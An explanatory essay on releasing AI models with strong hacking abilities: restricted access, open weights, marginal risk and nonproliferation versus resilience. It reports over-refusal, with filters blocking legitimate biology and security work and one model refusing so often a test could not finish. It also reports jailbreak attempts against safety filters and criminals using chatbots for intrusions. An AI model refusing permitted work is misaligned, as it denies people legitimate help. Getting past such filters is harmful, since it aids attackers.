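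### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Schneier and Lie compared Anthropic's announcement to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating for 89% of them. That figure doesn't measure how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Researchers testing similar models had found that the models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that was already fixed.

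A high rate of false alarms would make the model less useful to defenders, because maintainers have to spend hours on each report. But it would not necessarily make the model safe, because attackers can discard exploits that fail an automatic test, so false alarms mostly waste their computing time.

Anthropic has since supplied part of the missing figure. By November, reviewers had checked only about a sixth of the flaws from its open-source search. They confirmed 94% of those, but the sample may not be typical of the rest.

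To fix this, Schneier and Lie propose independent audits, requiring developers to publish overall performance figures, and funding access for academic and civil-society researchers. A developer can do all of this without publishing the model's weights, so a company that refuses all three is choosing more secrecy than restricting access requires.

### Who decides, and who profits

Axios reports that by June Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access, and OpenAI was vetting users for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Schneier and Lie object, without accusing Anthropic of bad faith, that a private company was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to protect first. If it missed something in a hospital or power grid, they argue, the people harmed would have had no say in that choice.

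If only some defenders can go first, someone has to choose them. Releasing the model to everyone would favour whoever acted fastest, which might well be the attackers. The government could choose instead of the company, and on 2 June an executive order set up federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The Stimson Center warns that officials could also use such powers to punish companies they dislike, noting that the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the power of either a company or a government.

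A developer can also profit from calling its model dangerous. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI sell their best hacking models while keeping a reputation for caution. Both companies were considering selling shares to the public. Anthropic gave up some income by keeping Mythos Preview from ordinary customers, but nine weeks later it released a public version of a newer model for less than half the price. One would expect the same sequence from a company that needed time to build safeguards and from one that wanted publicity before a launch.

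A developer's motive for warning about its model doesn't show whether the warning is true, and critics of restricted access have motives too. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give smaller defenders the same class of tools as attackers, and the company's business is hosting such models. Tests by government institutes are a better guide than either side's statements.

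### Alternatives and what they assume

Each way of releasing a model depends on a guess about how soon attackers could get an equivalent elsewhere, and such guesses are often wrong. In April, one critic of the restriction told Fortune (2026) that China would have a version of Mythos in five or six months and that an open-source one would follow "within a year or two". Anyone could download GLM-5.3 less than five months after the announcement.

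| Arrangement | Example | What it assumes about replication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Mythos Preview | Attackers will have no equivalent for months | Many defenders have no access |
| A public version with safeguards and a restricted one without | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The same, and few attackers can get past the filters | Filters block legitimate work |
| Wide access with monitoring | Saxe's proposal | Attackers already have open-weight models that are nearly as good | Monitoring misses some attackers |
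| A short delay before the weights come out | GLM-5.3 | Others will soon publish something similar | Defenders have time for very few repairs |
| Immediate release of the weights | Many earlier open-weight models | Attackers gain little they couldn't get elsewhere | Nobody can reverse a mistake |

#### Two versions of one model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. At first, Anthropic did not tell users about the switch if their request looked like an attempt at distillation. AI researchers protested, and the Stimson Center reports that Anthropic apologised and made those switches visible two days later.

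Anthropic offered rewards for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on many different requests, and more than 1,000 hours of testing found none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Three days after the launch, Amazon told the White House about a narrower jailbreak.

The filters sent at least one request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average doesn't show how often the most affected users were interrupted. A 4% rate could mean that every user is interrupted occasionally or that 4% of users are interrupted every time. Security staff and biologists were probably much closer to the second case, since Fable 5 initially passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic reduced interventions on medical and biological questions by 85%, and on hacking by about 60% for some users,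 according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The value of these filters depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. GLM-5.3 clearly beat Opus 4.8 when Japan's AI Safety Institute tested exploit-writing. Once GLM-5.3 was free to download, a defender who accepted Anthropic's fallback to Opus 4.8 had a weaker tool for this work than any attacker with rented chips. The filters still withheld Mythos 5's advantage over GLM-5.3, but that advantage is much smaller than Mythos 5's whole capability. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% and Mythos 5 at 78.0% on the same test.

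#### Wide access with monitoring

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) proposes giving defenders the strongest closed models without a long approval process. He would make the models' hacking abilities widely available, with developers watching for abuse and responding quickly. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He says defenders also have more reason than attackers to adopt AI quickly, because a skilled team can already break into almost any organisation by older methods.

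Saxe argues against restriction because it mainly inconveniences defenders. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and attackers can remove their safeguards and train them further for hacking. He therefore expects few serious attackers to rely on a closed model whose developer monitors its use.

Some attackers have done that, such as the young man who used Claude and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Monitoring can be better than it was in his case, but it has to distinguish a criminal looking for a flaw from an employee looking for the same flaw to fix it. Saxe's proposal also depends on timing. He made it on 1 July, when GLM-5.2 was available but nothing close to Mythos Preview was. Attackers then had much more to gain from wide access to the best closed models than they did after August.

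Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help attackers, but worries more about Chinese-controlled models running commands on servers throughout the democratic world. His argument is about who supplies the models that businesses depend on, and it could justify a release even if it made crime somewhat worse.

#### Z.ai's two weeks

Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and gave safety as a reason. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason for a delay before. Z.ai also borrowed Anthropic's language about expanding access responsibly. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced a competitor, although the Chinese government had begun discussing limits on the country's best models the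 month before.

A two-week delay is too short for many repairs. If defenders fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they fix about 11% in half a month. The delay may still have been useful for warning the makers of important software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools without depending on a few closed-model companies.

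The safeguards that Z.ai added in those two weeks were much less durable. Axios reports that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, but admitted it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once they had the weights. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page later showed 37 compressed versions and about 410,000 downloads in a month, though one user can account for many downloads. The full model has 753 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs ten H100 chips, which cost about $1,000 a day. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters and fits on five.

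#### Publishing at once

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 co-authors set out the general case for open weights. Users can adapt an open model to their own needs, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and study the model directly. More people get to decide how a model should behave, and fewer products depend on the same model, so a failure in one model does less damage. Most of these benefits don't require releasing the weights on the day the model launches.

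The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement over whether early release helps defenders on balance. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. When SaferAI tested the models, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving attacks or risky biology, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test.

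### Marginal risk

OpenAI justified releasing the full GPT-2 on the grounds that its marginal risk, the harm it added to what people could already do, was low. For example, a model that explains something already on Wikipedia adds little risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose assessing marginal risk in six steps. An assessor identifies the attackers and the kind of attack, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The assessor then gives evidence of what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that the analysis was incomplete in six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked.

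Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to two cases. Open models had already caused clear harm through fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could retrain the models to depict a particular person. In 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automatic tools and there was no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this.

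The second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview put both assumptions in doubt. Restricting the model was one way to preserve defenders' better access for a while. Publishing its weights would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders.

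Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't settle a release decision by itself. It doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the drawbacks of withholding it, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

#### When every developer points to the others

Judging each release by its marginal risk can make every release look harmless even when the releases together are not. Suppose any one of five developers could publish a model that would cause 100 units of harm, and further releases would add none. Each developer thinks each of the other four has an independent 70% chance of publishing. The chance that none of them will is 0.3^4, or about 0.8%, so each developer expects its own release to add only about 0.8 units. The five estimates add up to about 4 units, but the developers will almost certainly cause the full 100.

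Harm can also grow gradually. If each new model adds 5% to the harm that earlier models made possible, and everyone considers 5% acceptable, the harm will be 2.65 times as great after 20 releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario.

The marginal risk a developer reports therefore depends on what it compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The second baseline rises with every release. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used, and recommends that they state which one it is.

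A moving baseline should at least include only what attackers can get. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the strictest checks for open-weight models that surpass the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. This comparison could mislead if the frontier includes restricted models. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5, but criminals couldn't use Mythos 5, so it did not reduce what GLM-5.3 added to their capabilities.

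#### Does one developer's restraint matter?

In October 2025, the safety policies of at least six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) explains that some of these policies let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI's policy requires it to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

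They also list conditions under which weaker safeguards would leave misuse unchanged. Attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions often don't hold. A criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, or lack the skill to run a downloaded model, and two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

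Anthropic argues that a careful developer can't make the world safe by itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

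This is a stronger argument against stopping development than against withholding one model. Anthropic kept selling its other models and developing new ones while it restricted Mythos Preview. Withholding the weights achieved much more in April than it would have in December, because publishing them in April would have given criminals the capability almost five months before GLM-5.3 did.

A developer's choice can also change what others do. One commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* objected that simple calculations like the one above leave out the possibility of coordination. If the five developers in the example could agree to wait, and check that the others were waiting, each one's restraint would help protect against the full 100 units of harm. But a single developer outside the agreement could undo that protection.

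### Limiting the spread or preparing for it

Disagreements about particular releases often come from a broader choice between keeping a dangerous capability scarce and making society better able to cope with it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for the first approach, which they call nonproliferation, to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals. Among rival states, however, they expect the threat of sabotage to deter any country from trying to dominate AI, and they want governments to compete by strengthening their economies and armed forces.

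That division is hard to maintain in practice because a rival country's companies can publish their models' weights. A government deterred from seeking dominance might still let its companies give away a capable hacking model, which would reach the criminals the nonproliferation part of the strategy is meant to stop.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer the second approach. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. Their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* compares AI models with fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers are free to download and have long been far better than people at some kinds of bug-finding. Attackers could use them, but so could defenders, who had better access to their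 own systems and made fuzzing a routine part of security.

The comparison is useful but incomplete. A fuzzer typically reports that a program crashed, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the crash is exploitable. Mythos Preview's biggest advance was in that second step. Kapoor and Narayanan do expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

Some critics of nonproliferation think it is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One cheaper training method could break that barrier, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared. Enforcing nonproliferation would also require steadily more control over what people may publish. These critics cite a 1995 bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions online. They also cite the American export controls on encryption, which the government later relaxed.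 Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies and businesses, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. They argue that this makes restriction tempting even where it works less well.

The two strategies are compatible as long as people use the time a restriction gives them to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. The Stimson Center, which is also sceptical of restrictions, concedes that a temporary one may have been right for Mythos Preview. Preparation can make later releases safer, since a model that finds old flaws adds less risk once people have fixed them. Some measures serve both aims, such as screening orders for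 synthetic DNA, which keeps dangerous material hard to get whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

The strategies conflict once a comparable open-weight model appears. Someone who relies on scarcity then has a reason to want such models banned or their developers licensed, while someone who relies on resilience would give defenders the best tools and continue making repairs. The strategies also compete for money and attention. The Stimson Center notes that in the same year Washington introduced screening for frontier models, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency that helps protect the country's infrastructure from hackers.
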